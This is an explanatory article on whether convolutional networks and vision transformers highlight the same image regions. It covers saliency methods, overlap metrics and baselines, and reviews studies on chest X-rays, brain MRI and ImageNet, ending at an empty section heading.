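# Do convolutional networks and vision transformers highlight the same features in the same places?

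## The networks, the heatmaps and what "the same feature" can mean

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "fire truck". The class with the highest score is the label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled photographs. Most use one of two designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters at every position in the image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them using a mechanism called attention. When trained on the same photographs, the two kinds of network often give the same image the same label.

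Two networks can give an image the same label for different reasons. One might label a goldfinch correctly because of its beak, and another because of the thistle it is sitting on. Researchers who study representational convergence, the tendency of separately trained networks to arrive at similar internal representations, therefore compare what the networks respond to and where it is in the image. Their usual tool is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a network's output. An explanation method is the procedure that computes such a map from a trained network.

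### Three networks and their grids

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built VGG, a CNN named after their Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, almost entirely from filters of 3×3 pixels. A filter computes a weighted sum over the 3×3 neighbourhood of a pixel. The layer repeats this at every pixel with the same weights, so a filter that responds to a short diagonal edge does so anywhere in the image. The result is a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Later layers apply their filters to earlier feature maps and so cover more of the image. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7.

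Each of five pooling steps keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which halves the grid's width and height. A 224×224-pixel image passes through grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layers work on the 14×14 grid. Three fully connected layers, in which every output has a weight for every input, then turn the final 7×7 grid into 1,000 class scores.

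Deeper stacks of this kind were hard to train, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, addressed this with skip connections. Each block of layers in their network, ResNet, computes a function $F(x)$ of its input and adds the input back, so the output is $y = F(x) + x$ and the block only has to learn a correction. ResNet is otherwise still a stack of local filters, and its grid shrinks from 112 cells a side to 7, much as VGG's does. Unlike VGG, it then applies global average pooling, which averages each channel over all 49 remaining cells and passes on one number per channel. This discards the position of a response, so a beak in the top left and a beak in the bottom right can give the same average.

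*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard ViT. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, or token, and the network adds a learned position vector to it, because nothing else in the model marks where a patch came from. Before training, these position vectors hold no information about which patches are neighbours. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch, and the classifier uses its final state.

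In each attention layer, every token receives a mixture of information from all tokens. The layer computes the mixing weights separately for each image, and several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A small network then processes each token separately, and skip connections run around both steps. A patch in one corner can therefore receive information from the opposite corner in the first layer, while in VGG information has to spread a few pixels at a time. The grid stays at 14×14 from the first layer to the last, though some later transformers, such as the pyramid transformer PVT, shrink it in stages like a CNN.

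Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compare positions across the two designs by treating all of a ResNet's channels at one grid position as a token too. Every token in either network then corresponds to a location in the image, but the information it holds may come from elsewhere. In a CNN, that information comes from a neighbourhood around the location, which covers much of the image by the last layers, while a ViT's architecture sets no limit on where it comes from.

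### How a network becomes a heatmap

The oldest of the three methods that matter here is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier so simple that its score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of a weight tells how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with the derivative as its weights:

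$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel and colour, and the map shows the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel. The map has the full resolution of the image and tends to be noisy. The derivative measures how much the score would change under a tiny change to that pixel. If a score has already levelled off, the pixels that raised it can have a gradient near zero. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) overstates what the derivative measures when it describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at".

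Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes gradients with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ it averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ grid positions, which yields one weight per channel, and then adds up the channels with those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

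The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map is bright where the channels that favour class $c$ are active. The map is only as fine as the layer's grid, which is 14×14 for VGG and 7×7 for the last stage of a ResNet. Software then stretches it smoothly over the picture, which makes it look more precise than it is, since one cell of a 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that such a coarse map can locate a cat well but leave it unclear why the network labelled it "tiger cat".

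A ViT has no late convolutional layer, so Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, apply Grad-CAM to the patch tokens after a late attention block, treating them as the cells of a CNN's feature map. This assumes that each token holds information about its own patch, which, as noted above, it may not.

Attention rollout starts from the attention weights instead. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised it for language models. Take the matrix $W_{att}$ of a layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads, and mix it half and half with the identity matrix to account for the skip connection:

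$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

The method then multiplies these matrices through all the layers. Each entry of the resulting matrix sums every path by which information could have travelled from one input token to one final token, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. In a ViT, the heatmap is the class token's row, laid out as a 14×14 grid.

Rollout's calculation doesn't use the class, so the map is the same whichever class scores highest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out this difference from Grad-CAM. Eriksson and colleagues use a variant that does depend on the class, because it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score. Rollout also leaves out the small networks that process each token between attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026)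 treats it as a description of propagation through the attention weights alone, not of exactly how the network's internal states change. CNNs such as VGG and ResNet have no attention matrices, so a comparison between a ResNet's Grad-CAM map and a ViT's rollout map involves two different quantities as well as two networks.

How far to trust any of these maps depends on its faithfulness, which is how well it predicts what happens to the output when the image changes. A crude check is to blank out one piece of the input at a time and record how far the score falls. Abnar and Zuidema did this with text, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder.

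### Changing the image

A counterfactual edit skips the heatmap and alters the picture. It is a change to an image that moves a network's output towards a chosen other class. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take a photograph $I$ that a CNN labels as one bird, say a crested auklet, and a second photograph $I'$ that it labels as a red-faced cormorant. They then look for the fewest regions of the second that, pasted into the first, turn the label to cormorant. The pasting happens in the grid of feature maps $f$:

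$$f(I^*) = (1 - a)\circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $a$ holds a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $P$ rearranges the cells of the second image so that a beak can replace a beak. One way to search is to try every pair of cells, keep the swap that most raises the cormorant's score, and repeat until the label flips. On a 14×14 grid, the first swap takes 38,416 trials. An ordinary heatmap might mark the auklet's crown, neck and beak, even though the two species share much of this, while the edit picks out only the beak.

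A swap among one network's feature maps can't be applied to another network with different channels, so an edit has to be expressed in pixels before it can be tried on a second network. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, look for an image that changes the decision with high confidence, looks plausible and stays close to the original. Edits of this kind can spread over the whole picture, which makes it hard to tell which part of the edit changed the decision. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, confine the edit to a region fixed in advance.

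### Two networks and one bird's head

Suppose two networks, A and B, give the same correct label to a photograph of a bird, and both heatmaps are bright on the head. Network A relies on the outline of the beak. Network B relies on the texture of the feathers around it. Are the two using the same feature? People who say yes may have any of four claims in mind:

- The maps mark the same place (spatial agreement).
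- The networks respond to the same visual pattern, wherever it lies (feature agreement).
- They respond to the same pattern at the same place in this image.
- A pattern they share drives the decision in both.

Whether the two networks highlight the same place here depends on the resolution of the map. If the head is 40 pixels across, a 7×7 map has barely one cell for it, so the beak and feathers fall in the same cell and the maps agree. A finer input-gradient map of the same networks might separate them, with a bright beak for A and a bright cheek for B.

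The other claims depend on what else the networks contain. If A has no channel for feather texture and B has none for beaks, all three are false. But A may well have a feather-texture channel that is active on this head and carries no weight in the class score. Then both networks respond to the same pattern at the same place, but their class scores depend on different features. The table compares these cases with two others.

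| The case | Same place marked | Same pattern | Same pattern, same place | Shared pattern drives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uses the beak's outline, B the head feathers; neither responds to the other's pattern | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| The same, but A also has an idle feather-texture channel, active on the head | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Both use the same feather texture, A only on the head and B only on the wing | fails | holds | fails | holds |
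| Both use the beak's outline | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The wing case is possible for a CNN, even though its filters are the same everywhere, because a deep channel can combine a texture with its surroundings. Such a channel can respond to feathers next to an eye but not to the same feathers further down.

The same ambiguity arises with real birds. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a northern flicker, a woodpecker, that is brightest on the black eye and a red stripe on the head. The map does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts decided the label, or how much they mattered compared with the plumage. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) treats this as a basic fault of such maps, which show where an image matters to a network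 but not what the network uses there.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Overlap between two heatmaps can test spatial agreement if the maps are faithful, but it can't test anything further down the list. A and B would have high overlap.

To measure feature agreement, a researcher has to look inside the networks for channels, or combinations of channels, that respond alike across many images. Comparing each channel's average response per image tests whether the networks share a pattern, and comparing responses at each grid position also tests whether they share it at the same place. Both comparisons can mistake different features for the same one if those features usually occur together. Beaks and head feathers, for example, nearly always appear together in bird photographs, so A's beak channel and B's feather channel will rise and fall together and can look like a match. Only pictures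 that show one without the other, such as a smooth plastic bird or a close-up of plumage, would reveal the difference.

Some explanation methods show which pattern a network responded to as well as where it appeared. Achtibat and colleagues trace a network's class score back to the pixels through one chosen channel at a time, so that each channel gets its own heatmap. They then collect the example images in which that channel contributed most to the output, because a strongly active channel is not always a useful one. They name the channel from these examples ("red spot", "black eyes"), a step they admit is subjective. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) also separates a concept's presence from its contribution to the output. Its map of where a concept such as "spotted" appears is the same for every class, but the concept's contribution has a separate value for each class.

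Showing that a shared pattern drives both decisions requires changing the pattern and measuring both outputs. Covering the whole head would presumably lower both scores, but it removes the outline and the texture together, so it can't show which one mattered to each network. A better experiment reshapes the beak without changing the feathers, then smooths the feathers without changing the beak. In the example, reshaping the beak changes A's score and barely changes B's, and smoothing the feathers does the reverse. Region-constrained edits suit this experiment when the region contains only the part being tested. That is not enough for the feathers, because changing the texture within the region can also change the outline.

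Such a test also has to specify which other class the image's class is being compared with. The beak may help distinguish an auklet from a cormorant but be irrelevant for distinguishing an auklet from a dog, because any feathered head would be enough. Two networks can therefore rely on the same features for one comparison and different features for the other.

Real networks will seldom pass or fail any of these tests outright, so we need a baseline for judging how much they agree. The natural choice is the seed baseline, which is the agreement between two networks of the same architecture that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If two ResNets agree about the bird's head no better than a ResNet and a ViT do, the disagreement between the ResNet and the ViT is no evidence that architecture matters.

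## Measured overlap between heatmaps from different networks

Comparing the agreement between networks with a seed baseline requires a number for each, which side-by-side pictures don't provide. Two soft red patches on the same dog look alike to most people even when they share less than half of their area. Studies that measure agreement use the overlap of the brightest pixels, rank correlation or structural similarity. The choice of measure matters because the same two maps can score well on one and badly on another.

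### How the scores work

To measure overlap, keep only the brightest pixels of each map, say the top 10%. This gives two masks, $A$ and $B$. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Some medical papers use the Dice score instead, $D = 2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$. It holds the same information as the IoU, $J$, since $D = 2J/(1+J)$, but gives higher values for partial overlap. An IoU of 0.5 becomes a Dice score of 0.67. Both scores ignore differences in brightness within each mask and everything below the cutoff. A map with a sharp peak on a bird's beak and a map spread evenly over its head can produce the same mask. Some studies set the cutoff at a fixed brightness rather than a fixed share of pixels, so the masks can differ in size. If one covers 5% of the image and the other 20%,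 their IoU can't exceed 0.25, even when the small mask lies wholly inside the large one.

Spearman's rank correlation needs no cut. It orders all $n$ pixels from dimmest to brightest in each map and compares the two orders. With $d_i$ for the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means that two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The score doesn't reflect how much brighter one pixel is than the next, and it weights every pixel equally. If a bird fills a fifth of the photograph, four fifths of the pixels compared are background. Two networks' maps can then have a fairly high correlation because both rank the corners of the picture last. The maps can also both highlight the beak but have a low correlation because they order the pixels in an empty sky differently.

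Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the mean, the contrast and the pattern inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. A window where both maps are blank scores 1, so two mostly dark maps can score high even if they share no bright spots.

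All of these scores give little or no credit for near misses. If the speckles in two input-gradient maps fall on neighbouring pixels of the same beak, the IoU is zero. Blurring both maps first fixes this, but enough blur also merges the beak with the cheek.

### What unrelated maps would score

Suppose two masks fall at random and independently within some region, and each covers a share $p$ of it. They share about $p^2$ of the region and together cover about $2p - p^2$, so the expected IoU is roughly

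$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For masks that each cover 10% of the whole image, this is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. Now let both fall at random within the central quarter of the image. A tenth of the image is 40% of that quarter, so $p = 0.4$ and the expected IoU is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The score has risen fivefold, and the two networks still have no feature in common. (The formula suits scattered pixels. With compact blobs, single pairs vary much more and the average is somewhat higher.)

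Photographers usually put their subjects in the middle. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. A box drawn around the object covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point landed inside it about 61% of the time. The object's outline covered only 18%. By the formula, if two networks each marked a tenth of the image at random within such an outline, their IoU would be about 0.38. A score of that size may therefore mean only that both networks found the object.

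A practical centre baseline is the average agreement between network A's map of one photograph and network B's map of a different photograph, taken over many such pairs. This keeps the effects of each network's preference for the middle and its usual patch size, but removes the effect of the particular image. Agreement on the same photograph has to exceed this baseline before it can be attributed to the image itself.

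The seed baseline, the overlap between two networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, marks the upper end of the scale. For example, a ResNet and a ViT might reach an IoU of 0.30 on photographs where the centre baseline is 0.25. If two ResNets reach only 0.35, then 0.30 is halfway between the two baselines. If two ResNets reach 0.80, the same 0.30 is good evidence that the architectures produce different maps.

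Real seed baselines can be very low. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as known that heatmaps vary with the training seed. For glaucoma diagnosis from retinal photographs, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* correlates the maps of networks that share an architecture but were trained on different selections of images (folds). The median correlations mostly fall between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and are higher for ResNet50 and for Xception, another CNN. Changing the training images is a bigger change than reordering them, so these correlations are probably lower than they would be between networks that differ only in seed.

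*CASE* (2025) compares a single network's heatmap for its highest-scoring class with its heatmap for the runner-up, using the top 5% of pixels in each. On ResNet-50, many explanation methods produce two maps that share around half of those pixels or more, compared with 5% expected by chance. If maps for two different labels overlap that much within one network, the same overlap between two networks is weak evidence of which feature led either network to its label.

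### Two Inceptions and a DenseNet

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment that included a seed comparison in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a set of 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia in a set of 14,863. They used two CNNs: InceptionV3, which runs filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNet121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. For each disease, they trained InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet121 once. They then computed the SSIM between the heatmaps of the two InceptionV3s, and between those of InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. The three networks were about equally accurate on each disease.

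They repeated this with eight explanation methods, including the input gradient and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients averages them along a path from a baseline image to the real one. They also used XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over segments of the image, and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. The last two methods were guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals on the way back to the pixels, and its combination with Grad-CAM.

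For pneumonia, all eight methods produced more similar maps across two training runs of InceptionV3 than across different architectures. For pneumothorax, five methods did, while SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients produced more similar maps across architectures. Arun and colleagues don't list Grad-CAM in either group. They give exact averages in the text only for the best and worst methods. The last column of the table comes from their supplement, where they scored 50 random pairs of maps that one trained network produced for different X-rays.

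| Disease and method | Two InceptionV3s | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Maps of different X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| Pneumothorax, SmoothGrad | 0.176 | plotted only | 0.314 |
| Pneumothorax, input gradient | plotted only | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia, SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

Architecture usually mattered, but for XRAI the training run mattered more. On pneumonia, retraining the same architecture lowered the similarity (SSIM) from a perfect 1 to 0.836, and switching to DenseNet121 lowered it by a further 0.082. On pneumothorax, retraining lowered it by 0.357 and the switch by another 0.156. Retraining accounted for about two thirds of the drop in both cases, although SSIM losses don't strictly add up.

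Even that may overstate the effect of architecture. All the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, with a new final layer. If the two InceptionV3s started from the same downloaded weights, they had more in common than two networks trained from scratch would, so the seed baseline is too high.

Arun and colleagues chose an SSIM of 0.5 as their low baseline because it is the midpoint of the scale, but the last column shows why that is a poor choice. Under XRAI, maps of different patients scored 0.631 on pneumothorax, higher than the 0.487 between architectures for the same patient. The SmoothGrad and input-gradient figures are also below their different-patient baselines. Only XRAI on pneumonia exceeds its baseline, at 0.754 against 0.646. This baseline is strict, since both maps come from one network and share its tendencies. A fairer version would pair InceptionV3's map of one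 patient with DenseNet121's map of another. Another problem is that XRAI's pneumothorax maps for a trained network and for the same network with scrambled weights had an SSIM of 0.814, higher than for two trained networks.

The same study also shows how well position alone can locate a pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues averaged all the pneumothorax outlines in their training and validation sets into one fixed map, identical for every patient. They scored maps by how well their bright pixels picked out the outlined area, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The fixed map scored 0.142. XRAI scored 0.224, and no other method did significantly better than the fixed map.

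*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a shorter version of the same work, used Spearman correlation on the pneumonia data. Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across the two architectures in this version, but XRAI did in the longer one. The results may differ because the similarity score changed or because the networks were different.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also compares the effect of retraining with the effect of changing the architecture, using networks that model judgements of whether an image is authentic. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures correlated moderately on average, much less than maps from separate training runs of the same architecture. Even two versions of VGG produced different maps. Agreement across architectures also varied widely between images,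 from strong to weak. In this study, architecture clearly had an effect beyond that of retraining, which is the opposite of what the SmoothGrad result on pneumothorax would suggest.

### Regions from a transformer, shown to CNNs

None of the chest X-ray networks was a transformer. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, did include one, but they never computed the overlap of two heatmaps. They checked whether the regions that matter to one network are enough for another, which they call "harmonizing". They used a pretrained ViT and three pretrained CNNs from the EfficientNet family, B5, B6 and B7, without training them further, and computed a heatmap for either the ViT or B7. They then multiplied the photograph by the heatmap, which blacks out pixels with a score of zero, and gave the result to the network the heatmap came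 from and to B5 and B6.

They made the heatmaps in two ways. One was Grad-CAM. The other, Soundness Saliency, searches for a mask $M$ that preserves the network's output when another image $\bar{x}$ fills everything outside it:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \bar{x}$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the full photographs and then on the masked ones.

| Heatmap from | Method | Source network | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
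|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | Soundness Saliency | 78.4 → 74.1 | 75.9 → 73.6 | 77.3 → 73.8 |
| ViT | Soundness Saliency | 89.9 → 88.8 | 75.9 → 71.9 | 77.3 → 73.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Grad-CAM | 78.5 → 58.9 | 75.9 → 55.7 | 77.3 → 57.2 |
| ViT | Grad-CAM | 89.9 → 58.6 | 75.9 → 44.2 | 77.3 → 43.5 |

With Soundness Saliency, B6 lost 2.3 points when the regions came from its sibling B7 and 4.0 points when they came from the ViT. B5 lost 3.5 and 4.2. The CNNs therefore lost less than two extra points when they switched to a transformer's regions. With Grad-CAM the extra loss was 11 to 14 points, but the ViT itself lost 31 points on its own Grad-CAM regions, almost the same as B6 lost on them. Grad-CAM most likely cut out something that every network needed, and the gap probably has little to do with a mismatch between CNNs and transformers.

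Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data. Their figures are compatible with that, but also with much weaker conclusions. The paper does not report how much of each photograph the mask left visible, and nearly any classifier would recognise an object that was mostly visible. They also did not test a bright blob in the centre or a heatmap from another photograph, either of which would have shown how well a network can do from position alone. It is also unclear which photographs they used. They describe a difficult subset of ImageNet, but their link leads to the page for Imagenette, a set of ten classes known for being easy. That page also hosts a harder set of dog breeds.

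Even with those controls, a network's success on a masked region couldn't show whether it had used the beak or the feathers around it. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) found through cross-testing that networks of the same type were more alike than networks of different types, but this test has the same limit.

### Comparisons with human marks

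Because direct comparisons are lacking, researchers commonly compare each network with people instead. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) measured the IoU between networks' heatmaps and masks, collected by earlier researchers, of the areas that people considered important in 100 ImageNet photographs. They tested two CNNs, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B6, and two transformers, Swin and CaiT. With XRAI, the CNNs' heatmaps were clearly closer to the human masks, scoring 0.221 for EfficientNet and 0.197 for ResNet, against 0.082 for CaiT and 0.079 for Swin. With Grad-CAM, Swin rose from last to first at 0.264, followed by ResNet at 0.216, EfficientNet at 0.189 and CaiT at 0.101.

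The paper's abstract describes a reversal, with CNNs closer to people under XRAI and transformers closer under Grad-CAM. Its figures don't support the Grad-CAM claim, since CaiT is still the worst of the four networks under that method and the two transformers average 0.18 against 0.20 for the CNNs. Anyone ranking architectures by resemblance to people should still expect the order to change with the explanation method.

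Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) report much higher agreement in *Is our attention misplaced?*, which compares a ResNet50 and a ViT with radiologists' annotations on chest X-rays and mammograms. On the X-rays, the ViT agreed with the radiologists on 94.7% of pixels and the ResNet50 on 88.1%. On the mammograms, the ViT agreed on 97.0% and the ResNet50 on 94.9%. They take this as a point in favour of transformers.

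The score doesn't support that conclusion. It counts a pixel as agreement when the network and the radiologist both mark it or both leave it unmarked. If an annotation covers 5% of an X-ray, a blank heatmap scores 95%, and if the X-ray has no annotated finding, it scores 100%. The two networks also differed in heatmap method and training, as well as architecture. For the ResNet, Zhu and colleagues used occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records the change in the output. For the ViT, they used attention rollout, which does not depend on the class. The ResNet kept its frozen ImageNet features under a new classification layer, while the ViT was pretrained on medical images of the same kind.

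Suppose we set all this aside and accept that two networks each match human marks moderately well. They can still disagree with each other completely. Let people mark a bird's head, which fills 20% of the picture. Network A's mask covers the left half of the head and network B's the right half. Each has an IoU of 0.5 with the human mark, and their IoU with each other is 0. In general, because $1-J$ obeys the triangle inequality, two masks $A$ and $B$ and a human mark $H$ always satisfy

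$$J(A,B) \ge J(A,H) + J(B,H) - 1$$

Comparing each network with humans guarantees some overlap between the networks only if their two scores add up to more than 1. The sums of Morrison and colleagues' scores are well below that. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores that are high for the field. On a set of everyday objects, the average IoU with the outlined object is 0.496 for ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM and 0.512 for ViT-B/16 with its attention map. If both averages come from the same photographs, they guarantee an average overlap of only 0.008.

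Equal scores don't show that two networks highlight the same pixels either. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 score 0.301 and 0.302 on one measure of how well the top-ranked pixels fall inside an annotation, but those pixels could be different for each network. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* nevertheless measures consistency across architectures by the difference between the networks' average scores in the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel lands inside the annotation. Two networks whose brightest pixels always fell at opposite ends of the annotated region would get a perfect result.

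Human attention maps are also an unreliable standard for comparing networks, because people differ from one another. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), maps of where different people rested their eyes on the same image correlated at only 0.27 in one viewing task and 0.25 in another. Eye movements differ from deliberate marks, and maps pooled from many people are more stable. Still, a score of 0.2 against one person's map may be close to the best possible, and two networks with that score could be matching different parts of the map.

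### A ResNet and a ViT compared directly

In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the overlap between a CNN's heatmaps and a transformer's on brain scans. They fine-tuned a ResNet and a ViT to detect Alzheimer's disease in single MRI slices. For each network, they averaged the heatmaps of everyone it classified as having the disease and kept the brightest 10% of pixels as a mask. They then computed the Dice score between the two masks. They did this for each of nine explanation methods that work on both architectures.

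Overlap was highest on coronal slices, which cut the head from ear to ear. Backpropagated gradients gave a Dice score of 0.64, and LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, gave 0.67. These scores are equivalent to IoUs of 0.47 and 0.50, far above the 0.05 expected from random masks of the same size. On sagittal slices, which cut the head from front to back, the two networks' heatmaps had little or no overlap under any method. Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped little, whereas in the shorter chest X-ray study Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps for the two CNNs.

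The 0.67 figure compares heatmaps averaged over patients, so it does not measure agreement about individual patients. Martin and colleagues aligned every brain to a common template before training, so the hippocampus (a structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease) lies at nearly the same pixels in every scan. Averaging then removes most of what is particular to each patient, and two networks could produce similar averages while disagreeing on many single scans. Martin and colleagues also did not report a seed baseline, so it is unclear whether two ResNets trained from different random seeds would have agreed more closely.

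The networks may overlap less on sagittal slices because those slices lack a strong shared signal, leaving each network to pick up different weak ones. A slice down the middle of the head passes between the two hippocampi and misses both. The networks were also less accurate on sagittal slices, with balanced accuracies of 66% for the ViT and 69% for the ResNet, against 79% and 75% on coronal slices. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on patients and on healthy people, so guessing gives 50%.)

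There appears to be no large-scale measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much a CNN's heatmaps overlap with a ViT's on natural photographs. Among the closest studies, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares heatmaps from three ViT variants, but only through example pictures. In these, all three variants mark the relevant object but distribute the marks differently. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compares VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, a CNN with some design choices borrowed from transformers. It excludes transformers on the grounds that many explanation methods were built for CNNs.

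Nishankar and colleagues came closest to measuring this overlap. They computed heatmaps for eight networks, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, on the same 1,000 photographs. With Grad-CAM, 58% of the ResNet's heatmap and 56% of the ViT's fell inside the object's outline, about three times the share for a uniform map. Testing whether the two heatmaps cover the same part of the object would require one more calculation on the existing heatmaps and a second training run of each network for the seed baseline.

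## Tests of how far the explanation method shapes the heatmap

The overlap between a ResNet's heatmap and a ViT's depends on the explanation method as well as on the two networks. A method that mostly traces the edges in a photograph gives nearly the same map for every network, so even networks with little in common appear to agree. A method that suits only CNNs gives a sensible map for the ResNet and a poor one for the ViT, so the two appear to disagree even when both rely on the same feature, such as a bird's beak. An overlap score can't reveal either error because it compares only the finished maps. Researchers have to test the method itself, for example by deliberately damaging the network or by using images for which they already know what the heatmap should highlight.

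### Scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) devised the standard test for heatmaps that hardly depend on the network. They took a trained Inception v3 and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer that outputs the class scores back towards the pixels. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original, using rank correlation and SSIM among other measures. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that barely changes can't have depended much on it.

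The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, since their maps changed once the top layers were random. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same until the lowest layers were randomized too. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. It multiplies a gradient by the image, so the object's outline can show through even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a plain edge detector, which has no classes or learned weights, and its output looked much like some of the heatmaps.

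A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them. This network has not learned that beaks indicate birds, so a useful explanation method should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

A study of two architectures could easily adapt the first test by comparing network A's map with the map from a scrambled copy of network B. If these overlap about as much as the maps from A and the trained B, the agreement comes from the photograph and the explanation method. XRAI's pneumothorax maps would do badly on this test because they hardly changed when Arun and colleagues scrambled the network.

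Failing the test is a strong reason to doubt an explanation method, but it doesn't quite prove the method is inaccurate. A scrambled CNN still applies small filters at every position, and even random filters respond more strongly to edges than to empty sky, so an accurate map of a scrambled network may follow edges too. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mark the wrong pixels.

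### How a backward pass loses the class

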